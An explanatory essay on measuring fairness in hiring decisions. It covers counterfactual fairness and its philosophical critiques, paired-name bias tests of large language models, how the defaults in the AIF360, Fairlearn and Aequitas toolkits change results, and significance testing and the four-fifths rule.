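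Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, explain why ignoring a protected attribute such as race isn't enough to make a decision fair. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars, so owners of red cars have more accidents. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour and ignores race will overcharge them.

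Their alternative, counterfactual fairness, requires the decision to stay the same in a world where the person belonged to another group and everything caused by that membership had changed too. The analyst needs a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A simple one for hiring might be:

- Group → test score
- Aptitude → test score
- Test score → interview

Suppose aptitude is spread equally across two groups, but Group A's schools teach the material in the employer's test, and these lessons add ten points to each pupil's score. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Dora, in Group B, scores 65. She had no such lessons, so the analyst infers that her aptitude is worth 65 points. The analyst then changes her group to A and recalculates everything that depends on it. Her score rises to 75, and she gets an interview. The decision is therefore not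 counterfactually fair. The attribute flip misses this because it leaves her score at 65.

The employer could deduct ten points from Group A's scores before applying the cut-off. Decisions would then depend only on aptitude, which group membership doesn't affect in this diagram. But the system now uses the group column, so it can fail the attribute flip, as it does for Ellen, another applicant in Group B.

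| Applicant | System | Actual decision | Only the record changes to A | Group and its effects change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, 65 | Raw score | Reject | Reject (65) | Interview (75) |
| Ellen, 75 | Adjusted score | Interview | Reject (75 − 10 = 65) | Interview (85 − 10 = 75) |

The two tests give opposite verdicts on both systems, so a supplier that advertises a "counterfactual" test should say which one it ran. (The adjustment also amounts to cut-offs of 80 for Group A and 70 for Group B, which US employers may not use for race or sex.)

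The employer has a reason to count the ten points rather than remove them if the lessons taught skills that the job needs, but not if they taught only exam technique, which has no bearing on the work. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a hiring diagram in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. The computer scientist Judea Pearl counts only the direct route as discrimination. Kusner and colleagues allow for versions of their definition that block some routes and permit others, so whoever uses those versions has to decide which routes are acceptable.

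The diagram also rests on assumptions that nobody can fully check, because nobody can observe what Dora would have scored as a member of Group A. Kusner and colleagues tried their method on survey data from 21,790 US law students. They assumed that an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", affects entrance scores, college grades and first-year law grades, and that race and sex affect those results but not knowledge. Predicting first-year grades from estimated knowledge gave an error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. That is a modest loss of accuracy if the diagram is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't confirm such assumptions, because many different sets of equations fit the same data.

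If aptitude is spread equally across groups, selecting on it also equalises selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness is essentially the same as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Equal selection rates alone do not ensure that similar people are treated alike, since an employer could achieve them by screening Group A and drawing Group B's names by lottery.

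### Can race or sex change on its own?

The causal diagram treats group membership as something an analyst can change while leaving the rest of the person alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that sex or race works like this. Causal diagrams assume "modularity", meaning each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can change without disturbing the others. In the usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions case, sex is a trait that influences which department a person applies to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many such supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category. Without them, sex would be only a physical feature. Treating people worse because of that feature would be irrational or mean, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

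*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that calling an act "discrimination" both describes and condemns it. A counterfactual test therefore can't detect discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, which might each be possible even if they are not all possible together. They also consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) responds that an analyst must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world.

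A common reply is that experiments need to change only what the employer perceives. A researcher who swaps the name on a résumé changes the employer's belief about the applicant's race, not the applicant's actual race. Weinberger thinks this is close to correct, but prefers to say that the researcher manipulates a signal of race. Race can also affect an applicant's qualifications through earlier discrimination, and the current employer's perception can't explain that effect.

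In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question what a perception of race contains. If a prosecutor who sees a suspect as Black also forms beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record, an analyst who holds those beliefs fixed removes part of the perception under study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject such experiments, but they want researchers to state and defend their theory of what race is and their view of what treatment is just.

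Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that nobody can change race without changing the things that constitute it. They treat race as a high-level description of lower-level facts, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. A causal model can handle this if the analyst states which facts make up race. For example, an analyst who counts attendance at Howard University, a historically Black university, as part of race must vary it along with the name, while one who doesn't must hold it fixed. This seems the most practical reply, because testers can use it to decide what to write down before starting. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to make the normative judgement.

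### Paired tests of language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now screen applications or advise the people who do. A paired test gives a model two applications that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a stated characteristic, and compares the answers. Economists have long run such tests on human employers. In one field experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

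In an early test of language models, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a model to help write 70 decision scenarios, then varied the person's age, race and gender. Instructions such as telling the model that discrimination is illegal significantly reduced the differences in its decisions. However, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human raters checked only 29 of the scenarios, and that in two scenarios "yes" was the bad outcome, such as having an account suspended. An analysis that counts every "yes" as favourable would get those two wrong.

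Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real entry-level jobs, answering "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

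None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave explain the reversal. That is plausible, but their sample contains only one model from before 2024.

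An average gap can hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total. Together, these figures imply that about 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Kusner and colleagues note that an average effect can be zero even if a system strongly favours half the people and strongly disfavours the other half.

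### Context, wording and chance

A model that looks fair in a simple test may not stay fair in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias in simple tests when instructed not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between demographic groups by up to 12% despite the same instructions. Where biases appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a recruiter who read their reasoning would not have noticed the bias. The 12% gap was the largest across many combinations of model and context, and the experiments with real résumés used 111,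 all from information technology.

Karvonen and Marks found that models still showed bias when résumés had no names. They had added an alumni network to the anonymised résumés, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. A university may signal prestige as well as race, but the bias shrank significantly when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

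In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five mostly older models estimate a salary in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive", and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", so the wording may explain some or all of the gap.

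A follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models separated the effect of the male-coded descriptions from that of the male name, title and pronouns. The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four. They had no detectable effect in either role for GPT-4o-mini, so an auditor who changed everything at once would have had no basis for reporting a "name effect" for that model.

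When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary only on the name, while still showing them the full résumé, the gap widened in eight of the ten combinations. Their results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that most newer models favour women, because the two experiments used different cues and involved different decisions.

Chance also complicates paired tests, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the answer for an applicant is "yes" 80% of the time, whatever the name. The two answers in a pair will then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even without bias. Testers should therefore also send identical prompts twice, to check whether answers differ more often when the name changes.

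They can also collect many answers to each prompt and compare the rates. The sample code in *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) collects 25. Gao and colleagues instead turned the randomness off, so that a model gives its most likely answer. This removes most of the noise but can hide real differences. If changing the name raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 90%, the answer is "yes" both times.

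The newest model in these experiments dates from April 2026. Because the direction of bias has differed between models, employers should test the model, instructions and documents they actually use.

### What the newer libraries add

LangFair, a library from staff at the US health company CVS Health, is designed for such tests. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed sets of test questions don't represent the risks of a particular use, so users supply their own prompts. The library needs only the model's answers, so it suits commercial models whose inner workings users can't see. For yes-or-no decisions, it computes gaps between groups, such as differences in selection rates. For written answers, it can swap gender or race words in the prompt and compare the tone and wording of the two replies.

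Bouchard and colleagues call this a test of "counterfactual fairness", but in the terms used above it is an attribute flip, because it changes the word without changing anything that race or gender might have caused. LangFair's automatic mode for written answers searches the prompts for words that refer to protected groups and runs the swap only if it finds some. It would therefore skip a résumé that listed Howard University but contained no such word, although Karvonen and Marks found that models respond to that cue.

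*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader library with 33 metrics, 14 components for reducing bias and 14 checks on test data and scoring tools. Some metrics cover a model's internal representations of words, and others cover its decisions. The software checks that the model and data are the right kind for a metric before running it, and stores the settings with each result so that others can see how the user obtained it. The checks on test data and scoring tools are especially welcome because a badly built test or a biased program for rating the tone of answers can make a model look more or less biased than it is.

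Users still have to choose the groups, the population to compare them with and the thresholds. To compare true positive rates, FairLMs requires a model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group. It can check that the user has supplied a column of outcomes, but not that the outcomes are correct, for example that the people marked "qualified" could do the job.

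## Running a toolkit and reading its defaults

Suppose the invented employer has chosen an outcome, two groups and a metric. The software also has settings for which decision counts as the good one, which group to compare the others with, how to combine several gaps into one figure and how big a gap to tolerate. If the analyst leaves some of these blank, the package uses its defaults. AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas have different defaults, so the same data can look fairer in one than in another.

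### Loading the data

All three packages use each applicant's recorded outcome, decision and group, but in different forms. Fairlearn takes them as separate lists. Aequitas takes a single table, and can still compare selection rates if the outcome column is missing. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) takes two datasets, one with the recorded outcomes and one with the decisions.

AIF360 also has a simpler set of functions for a single dataset, and both sets include one named "disparate impact", which is the impact ratio. The single-dataset version compares the groups' shares of favourable labels, whatever those labels describe. If the analyst loads the employer's decisions, the result is 0.76. Loading the recorded outcomes by mistake gives 30% ÷ 50%, or 0.60, which is also a believable impact ratio but compares the shares of each group who count as qualified, not the shares the system selected.

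The analyst must also say which value is favourable. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, reproduce code from a public project on the Metropolitan Police's use of force. The project gives AIF360 the label "possession of a weapon" and sets 1 as the favourable value. If 1 means yes, as it normally does, the software treats being recorded as armed as a benefit. The program runs without an error, but an ethnic group that officers recorded as armed more often would appear to be favoured.

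### The employer's results in three packages

In the table below, the analyst named Group A as the privileged group in AIF360 and the reference group in Aequitas. The false discovery rate is the share of selected people who are unqualified (1 minus precision). The false omission rate is the share of rejected people who are qualified.

| Comparison | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
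| Difference in selection rates | −0.12 | 0.12 | – |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76, "unfair" |
| Equalised odds | Difference of 0 | Difference of 0 | Ratios of 1.00 for false positives and false negatives, both "fair" |
| Mistakes among selected people | False discovery rate ratio of 1.84 | Precision ratio of 0.79 | False discovery rate ratio of 1.84, "unfair" |
| Mistakes among rejected people | False omission rate ratio of 0.48 | 0.48, if the user supplies the formula | 0.48, "unfair" |

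A supplier could show a client only the equalised-odds difference of 0 and call the system unbiased. A campaigner with the same file could report that people shortlisted from Group B are 84% more likely to be unqualified than those from Group A. Precision and the false discovery rate contain the same information, but a precision ratio of 0.79 sounds much milder than a false discovery rate ratio of 1.84.

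Fairlearn can also test conditional demographic parity by comparing groups within each value of a control feature. With the trade certificate as the control feature, the ratio is 1 among both holders and non-holders, and the summary no longer shows the 12-point gap.

Watson OpenScale, a monitoring product, computes only the impact ratio unless the user selects other metrics, according to IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale*. With that setting, the employer's managers would see the impact ratio of 0.76 but not that the error rates were equal.

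### Choosing the group to compare with

AIF360 requires the user to name a privileged and an unprivileged group, and so to decide who is advantaged before seeing any results. The negative sign in −0.12 then shows that Group B has the lower rate. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* describes functions that need no such choice because they compare the highest rate with the lowest. They return 0.12 whichever group has the lower rate, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell which group is worse off.

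Aequitas compares every group with a reference group, which is the largest one unless the user chooses otherwise. (The employer's two groups are the same size, so the analyst has to choose.) That default treats the largest group's results as normal, even if that group is treated unusually well or badly. In the COMPAS data that Aequitas uses as a demonstration, the largest racial group is Black defendants. White defendants' false positive rate is about half that of Black defendants, so the software labels the white group "unfair". Another Aequitas example uses white people, men and people aged 25 to 45 as the reference groups, which moves the "unfair" label to Black defendants.

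An analyst can instead tell Aequitas to use the group with the lowest value of each metric as the reference group. That group is the best off when a high value is bad, as with false positives in a court, but the worst off when the metric is an employer's selection rate.

When there are only two groups, changing the reference group inverts the ratio but usually doesn't change the verdict, whereas with three groups it can. Suppose another employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from Group C (50%), 840 of 2,000 from Group D (42%) and 180 of 500 from Group E (36%).

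| Package and settings | Calculation | Within 0.8 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, lowest rate ÷ highest rate | 36% ÷ 50% = 0.72 | No |
| Aequitas, each group ÷ the largest group | C: 50% ÷ 42% = 1.19; E: 36% ÷ 42% = 0.86 | Yes |
| AIF360, D and E together ÷ C | 40.8% ÷ 50% = 0.82 | Yes |

Aequitas does not show the gap between C and E because it compares each of them only with D. AIF360 obscures the gap if the user groups D and E as "unprivileged", because the larger and more successful Group D dominates the average. Fairlearn's method is the safest of the three for a first look, but the analyst then has to check the separate rates to see which groups produced the 0.72.

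Metric names can also mislead. "Statistical parity" usually means equal selection rates, but in Aequitas "Impact Parity" compares selection rates and "Statistical Parity" compares each group's share of all the people selected. Group E's 180 places are 0.21 times Group D's 840, mainly because Group E is smaller. An auditor who mistook this figure for the impact ratio would report 0.21 instead of 0.86.

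### Combining several gaps into one number

Equalised odds involves two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, which a package has to combine to report a single number. AIF360's "average odds difference" is the mean of the two signed gaps. Suppose a different system selected 70% of Group B's qualified applicants and 30% of its unqualified ones, compared with 80% and 20% for Group A. The gaps, measured as Group B minus Group A, would be −10 and +10 percentage points, so the average odds difference would be zero.

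| Function | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360, average odds difference | (−0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 | 0 |
| AIF360, average absolute odds difference | (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 | 0.10 |
| AIF360 and Fairlearn, equalised odds difference | The larger of 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 |

This system is worse at judging Group B in both respects, yet the first function returns 0. According to the AIF360 documentation, a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", but this is wrong whenever two opposite gaps cancel out.

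When a contributor proposed adding an average of this kind to Fairlearn, one maintainer pointed out that gaps with opposite signs cancel out, and another was "very surprised" that AIF360 allowed it. They settled on an option that averages the absolute values of the gaps. One maintainer said they would generally advise calculating the two rates separately, which seems right, because a missed candidate and a wasted interview harm different people.

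By default, Fairlearn returns only the larger gap. This fits the view that a system is as unfair as its worst disparity. It also means that the result doesn't improve when an employer closes the smaller gap, and that a system with one 10-point gap gets the same result as a system with two.

Another option in Fairlearn compares each group with the whole population rather than with the other groups. The employer selects 880 of its 2,000 applicants, or 44%. Group B's 38% is 0.86 of that, so the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.86 and the difference falls from 12 points to 6. The gap is smaller because the 44% average includes Group B's own applicants, which brings it closer to their rate. An employer that wanted to report a ratio above 0.8 could get one by changing this setting alone.

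AIF360 also includes the generalised entropy index, a single score for inequality among all individuals. It gives each person a "benefit" equal to the prediction minus the outcome plus 1. An unqualified person who gets an interview has a benefit of 2, anyone judged correctly has 1, and a qualified person who is rejected has 0. With the usual setting, the index is:

½ × (average squared benefit ÷ squared average benefit − 1)

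For the employer, the index is ½ × (1.28 ÷ 1.04² − 1), or about 0.092. The average benefit is 1.00 in Group A and 1.08 in Group B. A version of the index that compares only these group averages gives 0.0007, less than 1% of the total. Anyone who uses the score accepts that an unqualified person with an interview is twice as well off as a qualified person with one, though few employers would agree with that if asked directly.

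### Pass marks, labels and colours

AIF360 and Fairlearn return numbers and leave the user to judge fairness. Fairlearn's maintainers warn that people often misapply the four-fifths rule outside US employment. Aequitas also labels results as fair or unfair. In the example in its *Understanding Output*, any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 counts as "fair", and the web report calls the whole model fair only if every chosen metric passes. Aequitas' charts can colour passing groups green and failing groups red.

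This makes a report quick to read, but a ratio of 0.79 gets the same label as one of 0.30. The colour can also mark the wrong group. The employer's false omission rate is 10% for Group B and 20% for Group A, a ratio of 0.48. Aequitas therefore labels Group B "unfair", even though Group A's rejected applicants were more often qualified.

Adding metrics to an Aequitas audit can only make the overall verdict stricter. In the Aequitas demonstration, the employer fails four of the six metrics, so the overall verdict is "unfair". But the sample settings file lists only two metrics, the false positive and false negative rates. The employer passes both, so an analyst who copied that list would get an overall verdict of "fair".

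The pass mark is easy to enter wrongly. In the settings file, the user writes 0.8. Saleiro and colleagues designed the web tool to ask for a "disparity intolerance", which is the permitted gap, so the user enters 20% there. Entering 80% instead widens the band to between 0.2 and 5, and all six of the employer's ratios would then pass.

Ratios also depend on which decision the analyst counts. The employer's selection rates have a ratio of 38% ÷ 50%, or 0.76, which fails, while its rejection rates have a ratio of 62% ÷ 50%, or 1.24, which just passes. The difference is 12 percentage points in both cases. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) conclude that analysts should prefer ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. Ratios have an advantage when rates are low, as in the food subsidy example. For the employer, however, it is safer to report both, along with the rates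 themselves.

### Other tools and newer versions

Google's What-If Tool has buttons that set cut-offs for each group to satisfy a chosen criterion, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity. It also has a setting for how heavily to weigh a false positive relative to a false negative, with a default ratio of 1. An employer that keeps this default treats a wasted interview and a missed candidate as equally bad.

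Amazon's SageMaker Clarify subtracts the disadvantaged group's selection rate from the advantaged group's, so it gives the employer's gap as +0.12, while AIF360 gives −0.12. OxonFair, whose developers include Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, is mainly for changing models. It lets the user set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. The employer would meet a minimum true positive rate of 80% but not one of 85%.

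Defaults can change between versions. The statistical parity function in an Oracle machine-learning package returned the largest ratio by default in version 23.1.1 and the average difference in version 23.2.0. Equality is 1 on the old scale and 0 on the new one, so a team that updated the package without changing its code could misread a fair result as a severely unfair one.

Fairlearn, the project that Weerts and colleagues describe, is still in active development. Version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, less than eight months after version 0.13.0. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes list support for Python 3.13 and the end of support for Python 3.9. The developers also noted in the metrics reference when features appeared or changed, which will help anyone repeating an old analysis. The older Aequitas instructions use separate steps for group rates, disparities and verdicts, while the newer ones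 use a single "Audit" command.

### How people use the libraries

Das and colleagues studied public code on GitHub to see what people do with fairness libraries. They started with 23 candidate libraries and kept 13 that work in Python. In March 2025 they searched GitHub and found 1,885 projects that might use at least one of the 13. They used a program to check whether each project actually called the library, then removed false matches by hand, which left 204 projects.

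About 71% of the projects were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials. The other 60 dealt with practical problems, including credit approval, restaurant inspections and keeping HIV patients in care. Of these 60, 50 used basic quantities such as the number of false positives, and only 10 directly used a ready-made group metric. The 50 may still have compared groups, since a programmer can build a metric from those counts. None of the 60 used a library's metrics for individual fairness or for subgroups such as women in Group B.

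The split between learning and practical work is uncertain. Das and colleagues excluded practical projects with a single contributor but had no such rule for tutorials, which raises the share of learning projects. They also searched only ordinary Python files and not notebooks, which probably lowers that share because people write most tutorials in notebooks. They could not see companies' private code. Using a library also doesn't always mean measuring bias. One project in the sample called a fairness library only to convert a file of comments to another format.

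To find out where people had trouble with the libraries, Das and colleagues collected 4,212 posts from the public pages where users and developers report problems. They had an algorithm group the posts by vocabulary, then labelled and merged the groups into ten topics. The largest topic, with 33% of posts, was how to use datasets. Requests for opinions made up 20%, questions about choosing and preparing a model's inputs 12%, and troubleshooting only 1%. Users reported datasets that caused errors and installations that failed on some operating systems. They also asked how to handle several protected characteristics together and how two metrics differed.

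More than half of the posts came from Fairlearn, and some of the "opinions" were developers discussing their own plans, so the percentages are a rough guide to users' difficulties. A bigger limitation is that people report only the problems they notice. For example, the police project also records how far the impact ratio is from 0.5, although a ratio of 1 means equality, so a system that selects one group at half the rate of the other meets the target exactly and a perfectly equal system misses it by 0.5. Neither this nor the odd choice of favourable label would produce an error message, so nobody would have had a reason to post about them.

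### Settings to record

Someone repeating the employer's analysis needs more than the names of the package and the metric. The entries below would be enough to reproduce the 0.76.

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Software | Fairlearn 0.14.0, Python 3.13 |
| Data | All 2,000 applicants at first screening, with dates and the number of rows dropped |
| Decision | 1 = shortlisted (favourable), score above 0.35 |
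| Recorded outcome | 1 = qualified, with a note of who judged this and how |
| Groups | A and B, as reported by applicants; none merged |
| Reference group | None; lowest rate compared with highest |
| Metric | Selection rate, as a ratio, with no control features |
| Aggregation | Between groups, not compared with the overall rate |
| Pass mark | 0.8, with the date on which the employer chose it |
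| Margin of error | 1,000 random resamples, with the seed |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so two runs with the same seed give the same result. The seed affects Fairlearn's margins of error, which Fairlearn estimates only if the user asks, by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. Aequitas Flow, by Jesus and colleagues, lets users keep an experiment's methods, datasets and random seed in one settings file that they can share.

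The analyst should also publish the eight counts in the employer's original table of right and wrong decisions. Readers can use them to calculate every group metric in the three packages that relies on decisions rather than scores, including those the employer chose not to show. Counts for very small groups might identify individuals, so the analyst may have to withhold some counts.

An analyst can easily catch mistakes by running the invented employer's table before the real data. With Group A as the privileged group, AIF360 should return an impact ratio of 0.76. If it returns 1.32, the analyst has swapped the groups. A result of 1.24 means the software is counting rejection as the favourable decision, and 0.60 means it is using the recorded outcomes instead of the decisions.

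## Judging whether a measured gap is real and large enough to matter

The invented employer's system selects 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B, so the toolkit reports an impact ratio of 0.76. Before acting on this figure, the employer should find out whether the gap would probably appear again with other applicants (its statistical significance) and whether it is big enough to matter (its practical significance). Statisticians have good methods for judging the first, but the second depends on which people lose out and what they lose.

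### Could the gap be luck?

The usual test compares the measured gap with the gaps that luck alone would produce. If a system selects shares s_A and s_B of groups with n_A and n_B members, and p is the selection rate of everyone together, then:

z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect by chance if both groups were equally likely to be selected. With 1,000 people per group, it is √(0.44 × 0.56 × 0.002), or 0.0222, so z is 0.12 ÷ 0.0222, or about 5.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries.

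If only 50 people apply from each group and the system selects 25 and 19, the rates are still 50% and 38%, but the standard error rises to 0.099 and z falls to 1.2. Luck would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.

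Testing whether a gap could be due to chance is useful even when the employer has a record of every applicant. The gap in those past decisions is a fact, but the test is about how the system will behave in future, when different people apply.

A result that isn't significant is weak evidence of fairness. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, a test with 50 people per group will find a significant gap less than a quarter of the time. Measured rates of 50% and 38% become significant at about 132 people per group.

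A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" because it gives a range of plausible values. If an analyst repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The last row of this table shows a much larger employer with a much smaller gap.

| People per group | Selection rates | z | Interval for the gap | Impact ratio | Interval for the ratio |
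|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 5.4 | 8 to 16 points | 0.76 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| 50 | 50% and 38% | 1.2 | −7 to 31 points | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.19 |
| 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 4.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 points | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

With 1,000 people per group, the employer can be confident that there is a gap, but not that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. The employer with 100,000 per group has a highly statistically significant gap that most people would call trivial, although it means 1,000 fewer interviews for one group.

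### Testing many jobs or groups

An employer that tests 20 fair jobs for bias at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes any false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and every one ranked above it. Here are five invented jobs:

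| p-value | No correction (limit 0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Flag | Flag (limit 0.01) | Flag |
| 0.012 | Flag | Flag (limit 0.02) | – |
| 0.028 | Flag | Flag (limit 0.03) | – |
| 0.045 | Flag | – (limit 0.04) | – |
| 0.200 | – | – (limit 0.05) | – |

Under suitable conditions, on average no more than 5% of the flagged results will be false alarms. (Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate. The metric of that name in Aequitas counts unqualified applicants, not mistaken tests.)

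The choice of correction for multiple tests is partly a value judgement. An employer facing accusations over 20 jobs will want a strict correction, but someone who applied for the fourth job in the table can reasonably object that her case became weaker only because the analyst also tested four other jobs.

### Why small groups exaggerate a gap

Luck also distorts the single figures that toolkits use to summarise many groups. Suppose a system gives ten groups the same 44% chance of selection, and 50 people apply from each. On average, the highest measured selection rate will exceed the lowest by about 22 percentage points. Fairlearn's default summary would show a difference of about 0.22 and a ratio of about 0.6. With 1,000 people per group, the average difference would be only about 5 points.

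Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including the highest-minus-lowest difference and the generalised entropy index. In simulations, all six overstated the true disparity on average. The overstatement can also mislead someone comparing two kinds of disparity. If users are spread evenly over 40 languages and 15 age bands, a model will seem to vary more by language than by age even when the true variation is the same, because each language has fewer people.

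For one summary, the variance between groups, there is an exact correction:

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the ten-group example, the sampling variance of each rate is 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 50, or 0.0049. The measured variance therefore averages 0.0049, even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the sampling variance removes this error.

Calculating a margin of error requires subtracting chance variation a second time. Analysts often estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the summary each time. These samples vary around the measured rates, which already vary around the true ones, so the results include chance variation twice. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model worked equally well. None of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the ordinary variance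 contained the true value of zero, and none did for the variance with a single correction. With a double correction, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

They then tried the method on census records of 48,842 people, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary intervals showed a clear disparity in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. Some groups in the test data were tiny. The oldest age band made up 0.1% of it, or roughly 15 people.

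A team that believes an exaggerated figure may retrain its model to close a gap that isn't there, and make the model worse for everyone. But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no gap, since a sample of 15 people can reveal only a very large one. Dropping small groups from the analysis avoids the statistical problem but ignores the people in them. It is better to report the wide interval while collecting more data.

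### The four-fifths rule

A z-score gives no indication of how big a gap has to be before someone should act. US employers have had a rule of thumb for that since 25 August 1978, the date that the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives for the adoption of the Uniform Guidelines. The four-fifths rule is looser in the Code of Federal Regulations than in most software. Enforcement agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions in both directions:

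- A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying.
- A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has made a group's applicants untypical.

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider data from a longer period or results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and the group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

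The exception for small numbers is essential. With 50 people per group, selecting one more person from Group B would raise the employer's ratio from 0.76 to 0.80, which meets the threshold. If a fair system gave each person a 44% chance of selection, one group's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about a third of the time. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also urged caution about the rule in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*.

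The EEOC planned to finish rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but the statute's disparate-impact provisions would remain.

### Should 80% be a standard?

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that computer scientists have mistaken a regulator's rule of thumb for a legal test. Failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a US court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and the parties may first have to argue over whom to compare. If women complain about the hiring of firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, the right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Even a clear gap doesn't settle the case, because the parties can still dispute whether the business needs the practice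 and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well.

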